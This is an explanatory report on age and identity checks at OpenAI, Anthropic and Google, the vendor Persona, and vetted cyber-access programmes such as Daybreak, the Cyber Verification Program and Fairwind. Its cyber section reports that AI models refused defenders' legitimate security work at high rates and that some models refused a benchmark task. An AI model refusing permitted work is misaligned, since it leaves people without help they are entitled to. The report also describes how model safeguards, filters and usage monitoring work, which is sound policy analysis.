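The rule is stricter where the law requires an age check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* (3 December 2026 copy) says that users in some places must verify their age to keep using the service. Italy is the only country it names, and users there may need both a selfie and an ID. Someone who misses the deadline may lose access until they verify their age, and OpenAI has deactivated accounts for this reason.

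To recover a deactivated account, a user completes a check through Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identities. Users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check. OpenAI warns that processing can take a few days.

The recovery check does not change the account's age category. An Italian adult who missed the deadline and whom ChatGPT had mistaken for a teenager would therefore have to pass Stripe's check to regain access to the account, and then Persona's to lift the restrictions.

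### The ID prompts of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 a developer known as Kai posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live selfie video in which the user had to turn their head and blink. Wallstreetcn took this as a sign that OpenAI was extending identity verification from flagged users to the wider public, and noted that OpenAI had updated its help page on identity requests a few hours earlier.

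OpenAI's own pages suggest that the combination Kai described is part of an age check, in which Persona can compare a live selfie with the photo on an ID. OpenAI's separate page on identity gives a copy of a government ID as an example of what the company may request and does not mention a selfie. The text of that page was the same in June and July, so the update that Wallstreetcn noticed is weak evidence of a new policy.

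The screenshot probably showed an age check, but it could have shown an identity check. OpenAI mentioned a copy of an ID only as an example, so an identity check could involve a selfie too. The distinction matters because an adult who declines an optional age check can keep using the teen version of ChatGPT, while OpenAI makes no exceptions to its identity check.

### Age checks on Google accounts

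People can use some features of the Gemini web app without signing in, according to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*. Google then has no account it can use to check their age or identity. People need a Google account to save their activity or use more features, and they must be at least 18 to sign in with a work account.

Google began estimating the ages of some US account holders in the summer of 2025, having already done so in other countries. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) describes a system that uses signals such as people's searches and the kinds of videos they watch on YouTube. If the system estimates that someone is probably under 18, Google notifies them and changes their settings. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can correct this with a selfie or a photo of an ID.

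Brooks, who runs Google's products for children and families, lists changes to YouTube, Maps, advertising and the Play app store, but does not mention Gemini. The estimate could still affect what the chatbot shows people, because it belongs to the Google account they also use for Gemini.

Google has a harsher rule for people who may be below the minimum age for managing their own account, which varies by country. According to Google's undated help page *Update your account to meet age requirements*, the user has 14 days to prove their age or let a parent supervise the account. They can use the account normally during that time. If they do neither, Google disables the account and deletes its data after 30 days. An account from a school or employer may not be eligible for parental supervision, and if it isn't, Google disables it immediately.

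An adult subject to this rule can often avoid showing an ID. Google also accepts a credit card, which it checks with a free authorisation request. In some regions, Google accepts digital IDs through its Chrome browser, whereas Anthropic's identity check would reject them.

### Real-name registration in China

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, in force since January 2023, cover services that use AI to generate text, images or sound. Providers must confirm their users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an ID card number, and may not let unverified users publish content through the service.

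A phone number can serve this purpose because Chinese phone companies must register each subscriber's identity. The authorities can then trace a chatbot account to a named person even if the app doesn't require an identity document.

### An adult flagged by mistake

Suppose a 35-year-old teacher lives in a country that doesn't require age checks. She plans lessons late at night with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and watches school science videos on YouTube. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wrongly conclude that she is under 18.

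| Company and date of the rule | What happens first | How she corrects the mistake | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, undated | Anthropic disables her Claude account | A selfie, an ID or Yoti's app | The account stays disabled |
| OpenAI, 28 November 2026 | ChatGPT switches to its teen version | A selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country | She keeps the teen version |
| Google, July 2025 | Google changes settings on YouTube, Maps and other services; no published effect on Gemini found | A selfie or an ID | The under-18 settings stay on |

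An adult mistaken for a minor loses the most access at Anthropic, because Claude has no version for teenagers. OpenAI can move a user whose age is in doubt to a more restricted service, while Anthropic can only allow full access or none. The adult can recover their Claude account without showing an identity document if Yoti's software estimates from a selfie that they are an adult.

If Anthropic flags a user for suspected abuse, a selfie alone is not enough to pass the identity check, which requires a physical ID. Even after confirming the user's identity, Anthropic can still ban them for the activity that raised the suspicion.

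## How a document-and-selfie check works and what it cannot show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the contractor Persona to check people's IDs. The San Francisco company also verifies users for LinkedIn and checks ages for Roblox (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Anthropic names Persona on its verification page. OpenAI's current page on organisation verification names no contractor, but developers who verified in 2025 did so on Persona's site.

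### From the photograph to the decision

The AI companies' help pages and Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, dated 9 April 2026, describe most of the check. It runs roughly in this order:

1. The user photographs a physical ID. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse scans, screenshots and photocopies, which are easier to doctor than a card in the hand.
2. Software examines the document. OpenAI may reject an ID that is expired, blurry, cropped or altered, or whose details do not match the account. Persona can also compare the details with outside records, such as government ID registries, credit bureaus and mobile phone companies.
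3. The user takes a live selfie, if the company asks for one. This makes it harder to use a stolen ID together with a photo of its owner.
4. Software measures the geometry of the face on the ID and the face in the selfie, and compares the two.
5. Persona may screen the person against lists, such as watchlists and lists of politicians and other officials.
6. The AI company approves or refuses the user.
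7. A user who fails may be able to try again or appeal.

The face comparison produces a similarity score, so someone has to set the threshold at which two faces count as a match. A higher threshold stops more people who are using a lookalike's passport, but it also rejects more honest people who have aged or grown a beard since the photo was taken.

It is hard to find out how much screening AI customers go through. Gioino reported that researchers who examined Persona's code in February 2026 counted 269 kinds of check. Some search for negative press coverage of a person in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the checks are options and that a client would not necessarily need them all. Persona later told the security firm Malwarebytes that no customer uses every check, according to the firm's *Age verification vendor Persona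 left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

OpenAI mentions risk screening for businesses, while Anthropic does not mention screening on its page. Neither company lists the checks it has enabled. Since OpenAI gives no details about individual decisions, a customer it rejects may not know whether the cause was poor lighting or a match on a screening list.

### Which documents each company accepts

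OpenAI and Anthropic accept passports, driving licences and national ID cards, but not digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. As of 22 October 2026, OpenAI also listed residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which could help people who live outside their country of citizenship. Anthropic listed neither as of 6 November, but it describes its list as "common examples", so it may accept other documents.

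OpenAI requires the ID to show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait, and to come from a country on its list. Anthropic asks for a legible, unexpired government ID with a photo and accepts documents from "most countries".

In May, Anthropic told users to have a phone or a computer with a camera ready. By November it listed only a phone, which could be a problem for someone who uses Claude on a desktop computer and does not own a phone.

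### Who keeps the images, and for how long

Under data protection law, the "controller" decides how to use personal data and the "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic is the controller for its identity checks and Persona is the processor. Persona says the same arrangement applies to all its customers.

| Question | Anthropic, 6 November 2026 | OpenAI, organisation verification, 22 October 2026 | Persona, 9 April 2026 |
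|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data? | Anthropic | Not stated | Persona's customer |
| Who stores the images? | Persona; Anthropic can view them there | Not stated | Persona, on the customer's behalf |
| How long? | Anthropic decides; no published period found | No published period found on the page | Face scans: up to three years after the user's last contact with Persona, depending on the customer's instructions |
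| Can the company train AI on them? | No | Not stated | No |
| When can authorities get them? | When valid legal process requires it | Not stated | When a law, warrant or subpoena requires it |

The three-year limit covers the facial measurements that Persona extracts from the ID and the selfie. For other personal data, which would include the passport photograph, Persona follows its customer's instructions and gives no maximum. Anthropic has told users that it sets the retention period but has not told them how long it is. The first version of its help page did not give the length either, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

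PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that OpenAI had stated a one-year limit on keeping biometric data, but the researchers found a three-year cap in Persona's code. Both figures could be correct, because Persona may allow its customers up to three years and OpenAI may have chosen one.

Persona deletes data sooner after age checks. By default it deletes everything as soon as it has a result, although a customer can ask it to keep some data to investigate fraud. If the user only takes a selfie for software to estimate their age, Persona always deletes the facial scan immediately.

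Because Anthropic chose not to copy the images, a break-in at its own servers would not expose a collection of passport images. That choice gives less protection against a court order. Anthropic controls the data and can open the records on Persona's platform, so a court could presumably order either company to produce them.

### Privacy objections and the companies' replies

Persona's policy allows it to gather much more for an identity check than the user hands over. It can collect information from public records and social media, infer a rough location from the user's IP address, and obtain account details from the user's mobile phone company. Anthropic says on its help page that it asks for "the minimum information required" to verify someone. Both could be true, since Persona's policy covers every service it sells and Anthropic may use only a few.

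Some users also object to Persona's investors. The venture capital firm Founders Fund, led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, The Next Web reported. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that works for governments. Song denies that Persona has any relationship with Palantir or with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Anthropic says it chose Persona for its technology, privacy controls and security. The shared investor may still worry people who already distrust Thiel, but it is not evidence that anyone else can see the data.

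On 16 February 2026, three security researchers published a post about nearly 2,500 files they had found on a Persona website, where anyone could open them. In *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's director of security explains that the files were "source maps", which turn a web page's compressed code back into the readable version its programmers wrote. Browsers already download the compressed code whenever someone uses the site.

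Harris writes that the files contained no customer data or passwords and that Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the post. He admits that Persona had no clear rule against leaving source maps on test sites and no automatic scan to find them. He also admits that an engineer named the site "onyx" after a Pokémon, which led people to connect it with Fivecast ONYX, a surveillance product that ICE had used.

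The incident is weak evidence that Persona would leak someone's passport. The Next Web described the files as "Persona data", but neither Gioino nor Malwarebytes reported that they included any user's records. What the code suggested about Persona's screening is more troubling. One of the researchers, who goes by vmfunc, complained that Song's first reply did not address something labelled "openai-watchlistdb". The label suggests a watchlist connected with OpenAI, but it does not show what the list contained or whom OpenAI checked against it.

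In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform, through a contractor, 5CA. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Appeals can therefore create a second collection of IDs outside the system that performs the checks. Anthropic's staff review appeals on Persona's platform instead of making their own copies, which should reduce this risk.

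Illinois law restricts the collection of facial geometry without proper consent and sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under that law. Persona asks for express consent before it scans a face. Its policy also requires US residents to give up the right to join a class action against Persona, or against one of its clients where Persona could share the liability. If courts enforce that clause, users would have to sue individually, and few people hire a lawyer to recover as little as $1,000.

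### When honest users fail

Some honest people cannot pass the check. On OpenAI's developer forum, many developers reported in 2025 that their verification session had expired and they could not start another. A developer in India bought credit, submitted a tax card and three selfies, and failed with no option to retry. Tax cards are not among the documents OpenAI lists, so the card may have been the problem, but the developer received no explanation.

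Forum posts can't show how common such failures are, because people whose check went smoothly have little reason to post. In these posts, developers quoted support staff as saying that OpenAI could not restart or override a failed session, so a failure could be final. OpenAI still does not let staff change a result, but Anthropic's users can ask the company to look at a failed check.

Where someone lives may also matter. According to PiunikaWeb, the researchers asked Persona why users in Ukraine appeared to be blocked although no sanctions applied to them.

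In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in the process it used to verify members of Daybreak Blue, a tier of its vetted access programme for security work. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but it did not guarantee that the owners would get their access back. It has not explained the fault or said how many people were affected. Since OpenAI removed access after correcting the fault, the process had probably approved people without checking them properly.

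### How many people a small error rate excludes

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published error rates for the document tests or the face comparison, and Persona gives none in its privacy policy. Song told Gioino that Persona's age checks for Discord had performed "incredibly well", without giving a figure. The scale of the problem can still be estimated by assuming an error rate.

If the check wrongly rejected 1% of honest users, 10,000 out of a million would fail. If the document test and the face comparison each wrongly rejected 1%, independently, about 19,900 would fail at least one.

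Retries help a lot if failures are random. Of the 10,000 people who fail a check with a 1% failure rate, only 100 would fail a second time and one a third time. But many causes persist between attempts, such as a worn card or an ID from a country the company does not support. If 4,000 of the 10,000 have a lasting problem, those 4,000 and 1% of the other 6,000 will fail the second attempt, for a total of about 4,060.

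Most of the people the check rejects could be honest even if it is good at catching impostors. Suppose it rejects 10,000 honest people and stops 950 of 1,000 impostors. Honest people then make up 91% of the 10,950 rejected. That share would be lower if impostors were more common among the people checked, as they might be if a company checked only accounts it already suspected.

This is a strong argument for letting a person review failed checks. But OpenAI has a reason to be cautious, because a fraudster who can't fool the software might talk a support agent into approving the account. It would be safer for the reviewer to look at the documents again than to rely on the customer's story.

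### For whom the account holder acts

Even an error-free check would show only that a particular person took part in it. If a researcher in Lima opens an account with her own passport and face, the company knows her name, but not who pays her or what they will do with the answers. She could later give her login to someone else or type in requests that her employer sends her, and she might not know who her employer really is.

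In October 2026, OpenAI described people in that last position in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers a Russian influence campaign that ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. In public, the centre studied the Indian diaspora and India's relations with countries in the region. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Russian operatives appeared to control the centre through an invented person.

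The centre hired local people to interview experts and write reports, and much of what it published was their own work. OpenAI concluded that they "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

Antoniuk and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) both relate OpenAI's description of the campaign, and neither mentions an ID check. The accounts belonged to operators who appeared to be in Russia and hid their location with VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another country. Neither report suggests that the local staff held accounts for the operation, so the campaign is not a known case of someone passing an ID check on behalf of a hidden employer.

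It does show that such an employer can recruit people who would pass the check. If the centre had asked one of its researchers to open a verified account, she could have used a genuine ID and truthfully named the centre as her employer. A business check would have required more, including proof that the organisation existed, but a front organisation can register like any other.

An ID check would still have hindered the operators. An invented person has no passport and no face to match it, so the operators would have needed a forged or borrowed document or a real person willing to take part. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person would have kept a single recruit from verifying several accounts. The name on the ID would also have given investigators someone to question.

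The operators' prompts revealed more about whom they worked for than an ID would have. According to NPR, they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI banned a separate group of Iranian accounts that had used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in small news outlets. The activity looked like the work of a firm that runs influence campaigns for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the firm. If an employee of the firm had verified an account, OpenAI would have known the employee's name and perhaps the firm's, but not the client's.

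## Vetted access to models with strong hacking abilities

A company can know a customer's name without knowing whether they have permission to break into the system they are asking about. This matters for hacking requests because a security team and a criminal look for the same flaws in the same software. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

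Those blocks also hinder people who defend systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Google had the same problem when it compared its own security model with competitors on code from its Chrome browser. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) left out competing versions newer than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because those versions refused the task.

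OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a programme that gives approved defenders more access than the public gets. OpenAI's is Daybreak, formerly known as Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program, which developed alongside a more selective scheme called Project Glasswing, and Google has the Fairwind Program. OpenAI and Anthropic accept individuals at their lowest tier, while Google has not published a way for individuals to apply. Only Anthropic has published a detailed list of the evidence it accepts.

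### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

Filters around an OpenAI model may block a hacking request, or the model itself may refuse it. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

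OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as building exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and getting around login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work. It should help more with defensive jobs, such as analysing malware, that the filters used to block by mistake, but OpenAI gave no completion rate for those.

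The gap between the tiers has since grown. In November 2026 OpenAI listed these rules:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
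| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

Blue therefore changes nothing on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, though OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. OpenAI's caution about Astra probably began in August, when, according to Axios, it delayed the model for reaching "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests.

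After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and some products also require the user to turn it on before making a request.

### The individual route to Blue

An individual applies on a page of the ChatGPT site. The steps, as OpenAI described them in November, are:

1. Be at least 18 and hold an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text, and register at least two secure sign-in methods.
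3. Make sure that at least one of the two is a physical security key.
4. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
5. Verify identity.
6. Choose which hardware key to use for Daybreak, and wait for the decision.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity step includes a government ID and extra signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona runs this check too.

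OpenAI can refuse applicants who complete every step, because it also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not say what would satisfy that last criterion, which presumably favours people with a record of finding security flaws over beginners.

### The hardware key and its moving deadline

Anyone who stole a Daybreak account after its owner passed the ID check would get the account's weaker safeguards. A hardware key makes this theft harder because its sign-in secret stays on the device, so a fake login page cannot capture it as it could a password.

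OpenAI accepts only security keys that have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard, and whose secret cannot be copied to another device. The key must also provide proof of its model when the user registers it. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager do not qualify. OpenAI also lists two models from the maker TrustKey as ineligible, without giving a reason.

The date by which members needed a key moved twice, and the requirement became stricter along the way:

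| Date of the rule | Deadline | What individual members needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Advanced Account Security, which accepted software passkeys |
| 10 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | A hardware security key |
| November 2026 | 1 October 2026, for existing members | Advanced Account Security and a qualifying hardware key |

The April rule in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) applied only to individuals who used the "most cyber capable and permissive models". Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. According to Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells a discounted bundle to OpenAI's users, the September requirement did start on time. The simplest explanation for the October date is that OpenAI applied the rule to new applicants first and gave existing members another month, but OpenAI has not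 said why the date changed.

This security carries a real risk that members will lock themselves out. Someone who loses their keys can start recovery with a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours. If they have also lost their recovery keys, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or remove the setting. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* also rules out standard email recovery.

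A member can also lose Daybreak but keep ChatGPT if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. Even after fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again and reapply to regain approval.

Advanced Account Security is not available on enterprise-managed accounts, so employees who use them depend on their employer to apply. Members of a smaller Business workspace who have individual approval still need the key.

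### Red, GPT-6 Cyber and the route for organisations

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first fills in an intake form, *Request Daybreak Access*. The form asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. The person named on the form then receives a request to verify the business, after which OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned work, but it does not appear to have published a list of certificates or documents it accepts as proof.

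Red needs its own approval. The organisation must also enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through its own system, so that it can cut off anyone who leaves. In August OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November it accepted only business and enterprise organisations for Red, though it acknowledged that a few individuals might have access as an exception.

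A Red organisation must apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws that stays within the limits researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a few approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

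By default, customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also give OpenAI an allowlist of network addresses. Someone who steals a customer's API key then can't use it from their own computer. The allowlist doesn't stop a dishonest employee who connects from an approved address, so monitoring has to catch that misuse.

All of this covers only internal work. A security firm that wants to use Daybreak for its clients needs to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets approved partners put the models into products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result.

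### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model for finding software flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

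Security professionals who did not meet that standard could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at the time relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic rebuilt the programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes this as a merger of the two programmes.

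Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organisations, an individual with a paid Claude plan could apply for access and expect an answer in two days. An approved individual would still face more restrictions than a professional testing team, because the access tier determines which hacking tasks the safeguards allow.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) sets out the tiers below. A red team attacks its employer's or client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

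| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
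| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

Every applicant verifies as an individual or as a business and describes their security work. For Defense Access, that description is the main evidence of purpose. Red Team Access requires more, and what counts depends on the applicant:

- A company's own red team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also names its leader and approximate size, and supplies testers' certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
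- A security firm needs one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE, a publicly catalogued software flaw.
- A smaller firm with none of those items must have been registered for at least a year and advertise its services publicly. It needs two testers with offensive security certificates and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.
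- A government red team gives much the same details as a company's, but does not have to prove that it has a security programme.

A certificate in offensive security shows that someone can break into a system, but not that they are honest. A client reference is better evidence because it shows that a client gave the firm permission and later confirmed it. In-house and government teams must also promise that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not say that it checks the individual approvals.

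Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid or a hospital is not enough to qualify. Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, what the agency sees or whether it can veto an application.

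### Anthropic's rules after approval

When Anthropic rebuilt its Defense Access programme, it required two-step sign-in and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the sign-in must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived API keys, so a key copied from an old script would not work. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which gives software short-lived credentials so it never has to store a permanent key.

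An organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest to phishing-resistant sign-in, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for these controls, though it enforces some settings itself. In its developer console, for example, neither tier works until an administrator turns API keys off.

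Every administrator of the organisation's console account counts towards the user caps. Red Team Access has a cap of 75, so a company with 15 administrators can add 60 other people. It may add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the programme's benefits until it is back within the limit.

Defense Access has much looser limits on who can use it. Every user on a Team plan gets it automatically, including people who don't work in security. Administrators on Enterprise plans can assign it by role.

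Members also give up some privacy. They must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff review activity that its software flags. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's top models can keep that exemption for internal work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models with their filters removed.

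Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology.

### Google's Fairwind Program

On 21 July 2026, Google announced a small pilot that would give only governments and trusted partners access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and only through CodeMender, its tool for finding and repairing flaws in code. On 2 September, it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms.

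The number of partners may overstate how many can use the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an undated page, says "a set of" partners get exclusive access to Gemini's cyber models, which suggests other partners get something less.

Google checks each applicant organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". It does not appear to have published what counts as a good record. An approved organisation may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Staff need individual logins and phishing-resistant sign-in, and the organisation must track who uses the model and how. It may not share or resell access.

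Google's tracking rule makes the customer responsible for some of the monitoring that Anthropic does itself. An employer is well placed to notice when one of its analysts is working on something nobody assigned. The rule would be a poor check on an organisation whose managers were misusing the model, and in that case Google depends on its background check and whatever monitoring it does itself.

Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google has not published a way for individuals to apply, a target time for decisions or any rule on how a partner can lose access.

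### The three programmes on the same points

| | OpenAI Daybreak, November 2026 | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, 6 October 2026 | Google Fairwind, undated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for Blue; organisations for Blue and Red | Individuals for Defense; organisations for all tiers | Organisations; no published individual route found |
| Proof of identity | Government ID for individuals; business verification for organisations | Physical photo ID and possibly a selfie; organisations add name, address and registration number | Background check on the organisation; no published ID requirement for staff found |
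| Proof of purpose | Description of the intended work; no published list of accepted evidence found | Description for Defense; certificates, reports or references for Red Team; authority over critical systems for Specialized | Security history and ethical record; no published list of accepted evidence found |
| Account security | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber | Two-step sign-in and seven-day API keys for Defense, stricter from 15 December; more for higher tiers | Individual logins, phishing-resistant sign-in and access controls |
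| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors use; approval does not include zero data retention | Data retention and human review of flagged activity by default | The partner tracks its employees' access and use |
| Removal | For individuals, a lapse in plan, key or security settings, or a policy decision | At Anthropic's discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies | No published rule found |

OpenAI has the strictest sign-in rule for individuals, and Anthropic asks organisations for the most evidence about what they do. Google's requirements are the hardest to judge from outside because they depend heavily on a background check whose criteria are not public.

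### An independent bug hunter

Take a woman in Nairobi who works alone and earns rewards for reporting flaws in web applications. She has no company.

At OpenAI she can apply for Blue if Daybreak is available in Kenya, but OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. She needs a paid plan, a hardware key and an ID. If OpenAI approves her, she gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra. She cannot apply for Red.

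Anthropic's Defense Access suits her better. She submits a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of her work, and she can link to a public bug bounty profile as evidence. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use, so she needs no second approval. She can use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real, but not to write a full exploit, which some bounty programmes reward more highly. That requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals.

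She could get around this by registering a company and reporting her next flaw in its name, since a security firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with one recent CVE credit. But she would also have to attest to background checks and network controls that make little sense for one person, and Anthropic warns that matching a category does not guarantee approval.

Google has not published a way for her to join Fairwind. As a Google Cloud customer, she could use CodeMender with publicly available Gemini models, but not with the special cyber model.

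### A small penetration-testing firm

A three-year-old firm in Lyon has eight staff. Clients pay it to attack their systems and report what it finds. Two of its testers hold offensive security certificates.

For this firm, permission to work for clients matters as much as the tier. OpenAI could approve it for Red after business verification, but Daybreak's internal-only rule excludes "externally offered security services". To serve clients, the firm would have to send OpenAI an expression of interest in the partner programme and wait to hear whether it was a good fit. OpenAI has published no minimum size for partners, but the partners it quotes include Accenture and Akamai, which are much larger than this firm.

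Under Anthropic's process, the firm sends its registration, a link to its services, the two certificates and a redacted report from the past year. It should hear back in about two weeks, though Anthropic says these reviews are running late. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. It then applies again to offer a managed service, and that review takes about another week. The firm's staff may use Claude on a client's systems, but the client must receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

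The certificates matter to a firm this small. If one of its two testers left before it applied, the firm would no longer meet the requirement for smaller firms and would need a CVE credit or an accreditation instead.

Fairwind is open to penetration testing teams inside partner organisations, and Flynn mentions "cybersecurity partners" among its intended users. But Google has not published whether a firm may use the model for client work. The firm would have to ask its Google Cloud account team, if it has one.

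### A hospital network

A network of twelve American hospitals employs ten security staff, who mostly respond to alerts and install patches. It has no red team.

All three companies have a program this applicant could apply to. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams, so the hospitals would fill in the intake form and verify the business. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and it aims to decide within two days. If the network hires an outside firm to test its systems by attacking them, that firm applies for Red Team Access itself. Google names healthcare providers among its priorities, so the hospitals have by far the best chance of the three applicants of getting access to Fairwind.

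The network may not need direct access to a model. Most of the software in a hospital comes from suppliers, and the hospital usually has neither the code nor the right to change it. It would gain more if those suppliers scanned their own products, or if the security tools it already buys ran on a stronger model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into such tools.

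### The case for giving defenders a head start

The argument for these programmes is that defenders who get a strong model before criminals do can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Such a model can find flaws that people have missed for years, and criminals will eventually have one as good. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Flynn makes the same argument for Fairwind and calls the period before others catch up an "adaptation window".

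Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. The second figure includes flaws of any severity, so it does not mean that the rate of serious discoveries rose tenfold.

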